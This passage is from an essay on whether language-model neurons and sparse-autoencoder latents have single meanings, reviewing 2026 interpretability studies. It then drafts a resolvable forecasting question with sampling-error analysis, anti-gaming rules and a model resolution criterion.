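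The V-shape description covers more than the two original cases. IBTimes UK reports that the neuron also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The new description is more than a new name for the old list, because a reader could predict the response to a pool table corner from "V shapes" but not from "cat faces or car fronts".

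It may still be incomplete. Cat legs are not an obvious V. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. An experimenter could separate the two accounts by measuring the neuron's activation on four kinds of image and fitting

$$a = \alpha + \beta_V V + \beta_C C$$

where *V* is 1 if the image contains a prominent V shape and *C* is 1 if it shows a cat or a car. The set would need pointed objects that are neither cats nor cars, as well as cats and cars photographed so that no V is visible. If β_C came out near zero, the V shape would be the whole story. If both coefficients were large, the neuron would respond to V shapes and, separately, to cats and cars, and the evaluator would again have to decide whether that is one meaning.

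Cammarata concludes from this neuron that calling a neuron polysemantic often means only that nobody has found a good explanation for it yet. The essay gives five possible reasons for that: bad tools, bad explanations, a network that learned poorly, a neuron that branched out in related directions, and superposition. Only the first two are about the observer rather than the network, and an evaluator who fails to find a meaning can't tell from that alone which reason applies.

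Part of the essay does describe a change in the network itself. Cammarata could easily interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. After Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, whereas under superposition one would expect more neurons that mix unrelated things. The comparison still relies on Cammarata's judgement, but a looser standard would affect both versions of the layer, so it can't easily explain why the original scored so badly. This is some of the best evidence in the essay, though it comes from an image model and not GPT-2 XL.

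### Counting modes instead of meanings

In November 2026, Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token to a few of its many small MLPs. They changed both the method and the question. Because whether a neuron counts as monosemantic can depend on what one calls a single concept, they focused mainly on the neuron's computational role and treated the similarity of its activating texts as secondary.

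For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it when it fires strongly and which later neurons use its output. They inferred what each of these small circuits does, then clustered circuits with similar functions into groups they call modes. Most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for the overwhelming share of their causal effect. The rest have only a few important modes.

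Weighting modes by effect is a more lenient standard than counting them. A neuron with one mode that has 95% of its effect and four others that share the remaining 5% has five roles by simple count, but counts as having mostly one here. The study includes, for example, a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. The number of modes also depends on how different two circuits must be before the clustering separates them, just as the number of meanings depends on the judge. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

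Their analysis also includes random-direction baselines, which matter because any direction in activation space might show few modes if the clustering is coarse enough. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts a precedent from 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that neurons in vision models did not seem more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. To credit neurons in particular, an evaluator should look at how far they outperform random directions as well as how many have one main mode.

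The companion paper gives a better reason than the essay did for discounting weak activations. For every token, the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts, 320 of 4,096 in each layer, and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If the weak activations contribute so little to the model's performance, explaining the strong ones covers most of what the neurons do.

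It is uncertain how far this generalises. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models, measuring the share of neurons each must keep to stay within the same 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9%, or about 14,000 neurons per token. The largest needed 21.5%, but this came to about 286,000 neurons per token because it has 36 times as many neurons. Even on the model that Goodfire tested, the share was higher under other ways of counting. Goodfire had left untouched one expert that processes every token. Counting that expert raises the share kept under Goodfire's rule to about 18%, although the model needs 12% if all the active neurons are ranked together.

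So a cut-off that hides weak activations while losing little of the computation in one model could hide much of it in another. inneratom-ai also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. When they grouped the same tokens by a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends less on token identity.

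### Predicting and writing new text

Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions in three ways that the essay had not. In one, a judge model that read only a neuron's description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternatives were random text. This tested the descriptions on new inputs, but the random passages made the test easy.

The second test resembles the one that OpenAI had thought best in 2023. The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model worse, and then put back activations that a simulator had predicted from the description. In symbols, the share of the damage that they repaired is

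$$R = \frac{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

where each *L* is the model's loss and *L*_ceiling is the lowest loss that the procedure could restore. They recovered 73% in the range of strong activations. A description that names the right topic but the wrong tokens should do badly here, so the result is more impressive than the 95%. It says little about weak firings, which the test leaves out.

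In the third test, a model used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions identify something that drives these neurons. But a neuron that responds to both cats and cars might also activate more strongly on a text about cats alone than on anything in the corpus, so this test can't show that a neuron has only one meaning.

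A neuron with two unrelated meanings could pass any of the three tests if its description mentioned both. The tests show that the descriptions are useful and often precise, but the claim that most neurons have one main role is based on the analysis of modes.

### What a neuron adds to the output

In the same month, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers working with Anthropic, asked in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* which concepts a neuron contributes to the model's output when it fires. They read these concepts from the neuron's output vector with a method they call the J-lens, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

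One of their neurons, in Llama 3.1 8B, adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about John the Evangelist. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. The neuron looks like a mixture of computer security and the Bible when judged by its inputs, but it adds only a single name to the output.

The 1% is a share of cases rather than neurons, and it counts only concepts that appear together, so it does not mean that 99% of neurons are monosemantic. A neuron that fires on ten unrelated topics still adds a multiple of the same vector each time, with only the size and sign varying. If its positive pole adds "John" and its negative pole adds "carburettor", it never contributes both at once and would pass in every case. The result strongly supports the single-effect reading but provides much less evidence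 about the shared-concept reading, on which the "John" neuron probably fails.

The difference helps explain why researchers could reach opposite conclusions within one year. In January, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) described polysemanticity as widespread, meaning that individual neurons respond to several distinct concepts. The "John" neuron fits that description and Shone and Dunlap's equally well.

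### What the critics dispute

Neel Nanda, who finds Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose, called the work interesting but said that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The neuron that first detected "iy" illustrates this objection. During training it came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and compares it to a branch putting out smaller branches. Each step makes sense, but the first and last items have little in common, so on the shared-concept reading the neuron has more than one meaning. Cammarata answers that the grouping is not arbitrary and that the meanings are similar from the network's point of view. Both can be right, because Nanda is judging whether the meanings are the same and Cammarata is judging whether they are grouped for a reason.

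Other criticisms are about how much can be concluded from single-meaning neurons. Chris Potts of Stanford described the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put researchers' understanding of top models' inner workings at less than 0.01%, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Nanda worries that a correct account of a neuron may still omit what it does in combination with others. A neuron for pointed objects might mean something different when it fires together with one for socks. Cammarata has since said that some people took the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. These criticisms don't change the 70% and 90% figures, because nearly every neuron in a network could have a clear main job while most of the network remained unexplained.

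The definition of a single-meaning neuron changed. In 2023, researchers tested whether a description could predict a neuron's activations. In the 2026 audits, they checked whether a judge could find one main job, with allowances for weak firings, offshoots and, on Qwen, the sign of the activation. The evidence changed too. Researchers found regularities that the 2023 tools hadn't detected, retrained an image model with much clearer neurons, and tested descriptions on new text. This evidence makes it hard to maintain that almost all neurons are hopeless mixtures, but it doesn't show what share would pass a strict single-meaning test, on GPT-2 XL or any other model.

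### Testing a description found afterwards

A judge who knows everything that activates a neuron can usually find something the items have in common. A unifying description deserves credit only if it also predicts new cases, including some that the old list would get wrong. The V shape has passed a version of this test with the pool table and the bullet train, though the result would be stronger if someone had written down the predictions first. "Adds the name John" also predicts that the neuron should help with other facts whose answer is John, such as the first name of Lennon or the surname of the singer Elton. If the neuron did not activate on most of them, "two facts about Johns" would be the more accurate description.

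Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, applied a practical version of this test to neuron descriptions. They chose neurons by what made them fire and what they contributed to the output, then used them to detect harmful text without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than trained classifiers. The interpretations therefore still apply to new text, at least for neurons chosen because they looked suitable.

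A chain such as "iy" to "do it yourself" is harder to test, because an ingenious judge can link almost any two things in a few steps. One control would be to take the separate jobs of many neurons, pair them at random across neurons, and ask judges who don't know which pairs are real whether each pair belongs together. Let *f* be the share of mismatched pairs for which they find a link, and *p* the share of neurons that they pass as having one main job. If they never miss a real link, the share of neurons whose jobs are actually unrelated is

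$$u = \frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

If judges linked half of the mismatched pairs, a reported 90% would mean that 20% of the units have unrelated functions, and a reported 70% would mean that 60% do. If they linked almost none, the reported shares would need almost no correction. inneratom-ai is planning a labelling study of the 90% claim, and adding mismatched pairs to it would take little extra work.

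## Writing a threshold that can be resolved

A forecasting question has to fix the counting rules before anyone knows the result. The draft question "By the end of 2027, will a published dictionary for an open model have at least 80% monosemantic latents?" fails the clairvoyance test, which Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* credit to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively how it resolves. Even someone who had seen every dictionary published by 2027 couldn't resolve this draft, because it doesn't specify which latents count or what makes a latent monosemantic.

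### Existing questions about interpretability

Nine web searches for interpretability questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and Manifold, a play-money prediction market, found none about monosemanticity. They found no interpretability questions on Metaculus. A question about monosemanticity may still exist, because none of the searches used the word "monosemantic" or either site's search tool.

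The closest match is Manifold's *Is superposition true?*, where traders have put the probability at 46%. Its creator defined the hypothesis fairly carefully but planned to resolve the question by poll. One listed sign of a "no" is that researchers have abandoned the area, and one sign of a "yes" is that they often use the assumption successfully. But researchers could abandon a true hypothesis or successfully use a false one.

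Other creators relied on their own judgement. Manifold's *AI honesty #3* is about whether tools for detecting deception will exist by 2027, and its creator admitted having no clear definition of "deceptive". One trader declined to bet until the wording was clearer. When questioned, the creator said that a tool with almost no false alarms would count if it caught 30% of deceptions, but not if it caught 1%. That is more useful than anything in the original wording, but it doesn't settle whether a tool that caught between 1% and 30% would count.

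A much larger market, Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful*, is about patterns that researchers find inside language models. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky resolves it by his personal judgement. The pattern must be of a kind that was unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Yudkowsky gave several examples that would not count, but traders still asked for one that would. He also sold all his shares to avoid an apparent conflict of interest, a precaution that any judge of such a question should take.

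Two questions that have resolved were easier to settle. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) resolved at 14% after its creator counted 29 problems in a public list, though two copies of the list differed by one problem. The title uses the word "solved", but the criteria count any problem with "existing work", which is a much weaker condition.

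Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* used ten predictions that Casper, an AI safety researcher, had made about Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. The first was that people would look at the inputs that activate latents and judge whether they seemed coherent. Casper gave this a 99% chance, but thought it wouldn't show that SAEs could compete with other methods in practical use. In 2025 the question's creator presumed that fewer than eight of the ten had happened, allowed a few days for objections and resolved the question "no". This method takes little effort, but it would have treated any result that nobody mentioned as nonexistent.

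A question's title can also fail to match its resolution criteria. Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* rules out partial answers and resolves only when researchers agree that the problem is fully solved. As a commenter pointed out, the creator won't learn from the resulting number what percentage has been solved. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* tells moderators to check whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria.

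### Rewriting the draft clause by clause

"By the end of 2027" could be the deadline for publishing the dictionary or for testing it. The revised question requires publication before January 1, 2028, UTC, and allows six more months for testing. It therefore excludes dictionaries that a company finishes in 2027 but publishes later.

In **"a published dictionary for an open model,"** "published" and "open" should mean that anyone can download the weights of both the dictionary and the language model without payment or approval. Ordinary words can cause disputes years later if they are left undefined. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on cultured meat that needed an arbiter, partly because nobody had defined "restaurant" or what it means to sell something regularly.

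The clause also needs a minimum size. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to AI forecasting questions, warns of spurious resolutions, which satisfy the wording but miss the point. It gives the example of a question about deaths in the South China Sea that would resolve "yes" if a battleship accidentally ran over a fishing boat. The equivalent here would be a dictionary of 50 latents for a toy model. A minimum size excludes claims about small models, even though they may contain some of the clearest latents.

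The word "a" causes a less obvious problem, because one lucky result among many dictionaries is enough to meet the criterion. Suppose developers publish 20 dictionaries, and 78% of the latents in each would pass a given test. If the resolver samples 400 latents from each, every dictionary has about an 18% chance of reaching 80% by luck, and the chance that at least one does is about 98%. The criterion therefore has to limit how many dictionaries the resolver tests, or require a result that would rarely occur by luck.

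**"At least 80% ... latents."** The denominator could be the whole dictionary, the latents that ever fire, or only those that someone scored. The revised question uses the whole dictionary and counts a latent as a failure if it fires too rarely to test. Developers can delete dead latents before publication without changing the reconstruction, so this rule isn't harsh on them. However, it also fails very rare latents, some of which may have a clear meaning.

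The revised question replaces **"monosemantic"** with a pass mark on the intruder test, where a judge picks out the one extract that doesn't activate the latent. The test doesn't need a written description of the latent, so resolvers can't disagree about the wording. It mostly follows the shared-concept reading and doesn't test the single-effect or true-feature readings at all, because the judge sees neither the latent's effect on the output nor the network's own features.

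Metaculus assumes that a question is about the true answer, not what a particular source reports, unless the author says otherwise. Nobody can look up the true answer here, so the author should say that the question is about the result of a named test and mention the test in the headline.

Even a named test isn't precise enough if the software can vary. Chen found several ways in which two careful people could get different numbers from the same public tools:

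- On 112 of 1,001 fuzzing runs, the score that Neuronpedia displays differs from the one obtained by recounting the stored verdicts.
- In EleutherAI's library, a setting called "center_examples" has done the opposite of what its name suggests since a particular code change.
- When Chen recomputed activations without a start-of-text marker, they had a median correlation of only 0.08 with the stored values. With the marker, it was 0.98.
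- Scoring identical inputs twice with the commercial model Jev gave exactly the same value for fewer than 10% of tokens, though the two sets of values correlated above 0.99.

The first three are reasons to settle on the exact code and publish it with the question. The last suggests that small differences will remain even then, so the question should name one team whose run will decide the answer.

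### The error at the cut-off

Each latent's score comes from a limited number of trials, so some latents pass or fail by luck. Suppose every latent has a true intruder accuracy of 0.75, meaning the judge would be right 75% of the time over endless trials, and the pass mark is 0.8. None should pass. With 15 trials, a latent needs 12 right answers, and the chance of getting them is

$$\sum_{k=12}^{15}\binom{15}{k}\,0.75^k\,0.25^{15-k} \approx 0.46$$

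46% of the latents would pass. A perfect judge would also score 0.75 on the latent that fires equally often on Korean text and HTTP requests, when the intruder is ordinary English. With 15 trials, that latent would pass nearly half the time, even though it has two unrelated meanings.

The errors also run the other way. The table shows how often latents of different quality pass:

| True accuracy | 12 of 15 right | 80 of 100 right | 83 of 100 right |
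|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 46% | 15% | 4% |
| 0.85 | 82% | 93% | 76% |
| 0.90 | 94% | over 99% | 99% |

If 80% of a dictionary's latents had a true accuracy of 0.85 and the rest 0.75, the correct answer would be "yes". With 15 trials, however, we would expect only about 75% of the latents to pass, so the question would probably resolve "no". Testing more latents wouldn't help, because it would only estimate that 75% more precisely.

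More trials per latent would help. If that is too expensive, the resolver can use the spread of the scores to estimate how much of it is luck. With *n* trials per latent, the variance of the observed scores is

$$s^2 = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\tau^2$$

where μ is the average accuracy and τ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies. If the scores average 0.75 over 15 trials each and their standard deviation is about 0.11, luck accounts for all of it, and the latents are probably all alike. If the standard deviation is 0.15, then τ is about 0.10. Assuming the true accuracies follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, about half the latents would score 0.8 or more, but only about 35% would have a true accuracy that high.

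This correction depends on the assumed distribution, which could be badly wrong for a dictionary with one group of very clear latents and another of very unclear ones. A stricter pass mark is easier to check. Requiring 83 right answers out of 100 passes only 4% of latents with a true accuracy of 0.75, but it also rejects about a quarter of those at 0.85.

The share of passing latents has its own error because the resolver tests only a sample. For *N* latents and an observed share *p*, the approximate 95% interval is

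$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With 400 latents and a share of 80%, the interval extends about four percentage points either way. The revised question resolves "yes" only if the whole interval is at or above 80%, which requires at least 335 of the 400 latents to pass. In the example of 20 dictionaries with a true share of 78%, this rule reduces the chance of a false "yes" from about 98% to about 5%.

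The rule also means that the question resolves "no" for a dictionary with a measured share of 82%, even though the headline threshold is "at least 80%". *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* acknowledges that precise criteria sometimes go against the answer most people would consider obvious. The question writer can limit the surprise by stating the rule next to the headline figure and publishing the measured share and its interval however the question resolves.

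### Passing without making latents clearer

A developer can reach 80% more easily than by training better latents, and the simplest way is to add latents for single words. Suppose 6,000 of a dictionary's 10,000 latents pass, and the developer adds another 10,000 that each fire on one common word. If the new latents all pass, the share rises from 60% to 80% (16,000 of 20,000), although the original latents haven't changed. This should be easy, since even SAEs trained on randomised networks have latents for single words that score well. A larger dictionary that splits each good latent into several has a similar effect.

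The criterion can leave out latents that fire almost entirely on one token. This is somewhat unfair, because a latent for "papers" has one meaning on the shared-concept reading, but few people who ask whether dictionaries have become monosemantic want to know how many single-token latents they contain. Splitting is harder to prevent, because the narrower latents may be just as legitimate as the broad one they replace. A limit on dictionary size at least stops a developer from splitting latents indefinitely.

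Deleting dense latents barely changes a share that counts each latent once, because there are so few of them, but it changes a share weighted by firings much more. In the made-up dictionary used earlier, if the dense latents count as failures, deleting them raises the weighted share from 53% to exactly 80%. Requiring a minimum reconstruction quality discourages such deletions, since some dense latents follow the directions in which activations vary most.

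A developer could also score every latent and delete the ones that fail. If the deleted latents were unclear and the reconstruction stays good, this improves the dictionary. But much of the apparent gain can come from luck. If every latent has a true accuracy of 0.75 and the developer keeps the 46% that pass with 15 trials, all the remaining latents will pass on the same trials, but only 46% of them will pass on fresh ones. The resolver should therefore use texts that didn't exist when the developer published the dictionary.

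Easy negatives raise every dictionary's score, because the judge needs only a rough idea of what a latent responds to. Layout cues like those described earlier can also raise scores, and Chen acknowledges that people could use them to inflate results.

Chen trained a small scorer directly on such data, using Neuronpedia's stored texts for 360 latents, to predict where latents fire. It scored 0.526 on 100 latents it hadn't seen. The same model trained without any descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% as much, so most of the first scorer's performance didn't require knowing what a latent meant. On natural text, where a latent's strongest activation could fall anywhere, the score of the model trained with descriptions dropped to 0.193. Chen trained a scorer rather than a dictionary, but a developer who used the same texts to choose between training methods could be misled in the same way.

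Training towards a score can also be legitimate. The guided SAE discussed earlier is designed to isolate labelled concepts, and it nearly doubled an ordinary SAE's score for doing so (FMS). But if a forecasting question used FMS on concepts known in advance, the result would depend partly on whether a developer had trained on those concepts, and it would be weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

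### Three ways to resolve the question

The author could resolve the question using a named score, the verdict of a blind panel, or a later result, such as how well someone can predict new activations.

| Design | Clarity | Cost | Resistance to gaming | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named score | High, if the code and judge are fixed | Low | Poor on public texts, better on fresh ones | Depends on the test, and a rare second meaning can pass |
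| Blind panel | Moderate, since raters can differ | High | Good, if raters don't know whose latents they see | Closest to the shared-concept reading |
| Predicting new activations | High | Moderate | Good, since nobody has the texts in advance | Tests the description, which may contain an "or" |
| Success in a task | High, if the task and baseline are fixed | Varies | Depends on whether the developer knows the task | Tests usefulness more than meaning |

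A named score is cheap to compute. Testing 400 latents, each with 100 sets of five extracts, means reading 200,000 extracts. At the price EleutherAI's researchers estimated for detection in 2024, this would cost about $12, though longer instructions or a better judge would add to that. Setting up and checking the code would take much longer than running the test. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, so somebody else has to run the test and publish the result.

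This creates another risk, which *Best practices for question writing* calls a trivial pathway. The guide's example is a question about when an AI will play Angry Birds at a superhuman level, where the answer depends mainly on whether anyone bothers to build one. If the question resolves "no" when nobody runs the intruder test, forecasters will be predicting whether researchers run it instead of how good the dictionaries are. The question's author should arrange for a team to run the test, and should cancel the question if the team doesn't.

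A blind panel can notice things that a fixed test misses, such as a second meaning that appears in one firing out of ten. But at 30 seconds per set, the same 40,000 sets would take one person about 333 hours. A panel could instead read 50 examples for each of 100 latents and decide whether they share one concept, which is quicker but again raises the problem of what counts as one concept. Raters would also need mismatched control items like those proposed earlier for neurons. With those controls, a panel is the most valid of the designs if "monosemantic" means that a latent's examples share one concept, and it is far better than one named judge or an open poll.

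Predicting new activations is the hardest design to game. The developer submits a description of each latent by a fixed date, and the resolver tests the descriptions on text written afterwards. A latent described as "Korean text or HTTP requests" could still score very well despite covering two unrelated concepts, so this design suits the predictive-description reading and not the shared-concept one.

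Success on a task is less direct evidence that latents have one meaning. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with random parts sometimes came close to trained ones on probing and editing, so success on those tasks doesn't show that a dictionary's latents each have one meaning. Commercial success would be even less direct evidence. Manifold's *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get* concerns revenue from mechanistic interpretability in 2028, and its creator will resolve it in 2030 using a best estimate. That revenue could depend more on sales and pricing than on whether any latent has one meaning.

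van der Ben and colleagues regard description-based scores and tests of a latent's effects as complementary, because the first can cover millions of latents and the second show what a latent does to the model's behaviour. For a question about single meanings, the best compromise is probably a named score on fresh text, with a small blind panel to check the judge.

### A model criterion

The revised question could read, "Will a dictionary published before January 1, 2028 have at least 80% of its latents pass the intruder test below?" The numbers are judgement calls, but the question's author has to fix them before the question opens.

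1. **Eligibility.** The dictionary is a sparse autoencoder or transcoder for one layer of a language model with at least one billion parameters. Anyone can download both without payment or approval. The dictionary has between 16,384 and 131,072 latents, with 20 to 200 active on an average token, and explains at least 70% of the variance in what it was trained to reconstruct or predict.
2. **Nominations.** Anyone may nominate a dictionary until January 31, 2028. The testing team takes the first ten eligible ones, with no more than two from any developer.
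3. **Texts.** The team collects two separate samples of 100 million tokens from web pages first published in January 2028, and runs the whole test once on each.
4. **Latents.** The team draws 400 latents at random from the whole dictionary, using a random seed published after nominations close. It replaces any latent with more than 90% of its firings on one token, and reports how many it replaced. Dense latents stay in. A latent that fires in fewer than 400 separate extracts fails.
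5. **Trials.** Each latent gets 100 sets of four activating extracts and one intruder, all 32 tokens long and cut at random positions. The team draws the activating extracts from all of the latent's firings, weak and strong. Half the intruders are random silent texts. The other half are silent texts that activate the latent with the most similar decoder direction.
6. **Marks.** The number and positions of highlighted tokens follow the same distribution in intruders as in activating extracts. A simple rule that sees only the marks must do no better than chance, apart from sampling error.
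7. **Judge.** The question names one version of one language model as the judge, and a second as a fallback in case the first is withdrawn. Two people with no stake in the result also judge 20 sets for each of 50 latents, without knowing which dictionary they come from. If the rank correlation between their average scores and the judge's is below 0.6, the team uses the fallback judge, which must pass the same check.
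8. **Pass mark.** A latent passes with at least 83 right answers out of 100. The dictionary passes with at least 335 of 400 latents, on both samples of text.
9. **Random baseline.** The team trains an SAE or transcoder of the same size and sparsity on the same layer, with a random, frozen encoder. The nominated dictionary's share of passing latents must be at least 20 percentage points higher on both samples.
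10. **Resolution.** The question resolves "yes" if any tested dictionary meets every condition, and "no" if none does. If the team hasn't published its results, code and judge's answers by June 30, 2028, or if neither judge passes the check, the question is void. Members of the team may not bet on it.

Because examples are drawn from all of a latent's firings, a set can contain both strong and weak ones. A latent that means one thing when it fires strongly and another when it fires weakly can no longer pass just because each set contains only one kind. The harder intruders also make a latent with gaps more likely to fail. If a "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short" because a similar latent fires on it instead, "short" can now appear in the intruder, and the judge will have little reason to pick it. Some narrow latents will fail for the same reason, even if the network does treat the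 text they fire on differently from the similar text in the intruder.

The two samples of text serve as a repeated draw. van der Ben and colleagues stress that passing a stability check is necessary but doesn't guarantee validity, so the criterion also includes human judges and a random baseline. The baseline takes little compute. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 500 million tokens in about 12 hours on a single GPU, though SAEs for larger language models would take longer.

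The headline's 80% threshold may be a poor choice. *Best practices for question writing* recommends setting thresholds where the outcome is most uncertain. When people took an easier version of the intruder test on SAEs for a very small language model, only a third of the latents scored above 80%. If today's best dictionaries do only somewhat better, a question that requires 80% of latents to pass a harder test will almost certainly resolve "no". The author should try the test on two or three current dictionaries before opening the question, then ask about several thresholds, such as 40%, 60% and 80%, under the same rules.
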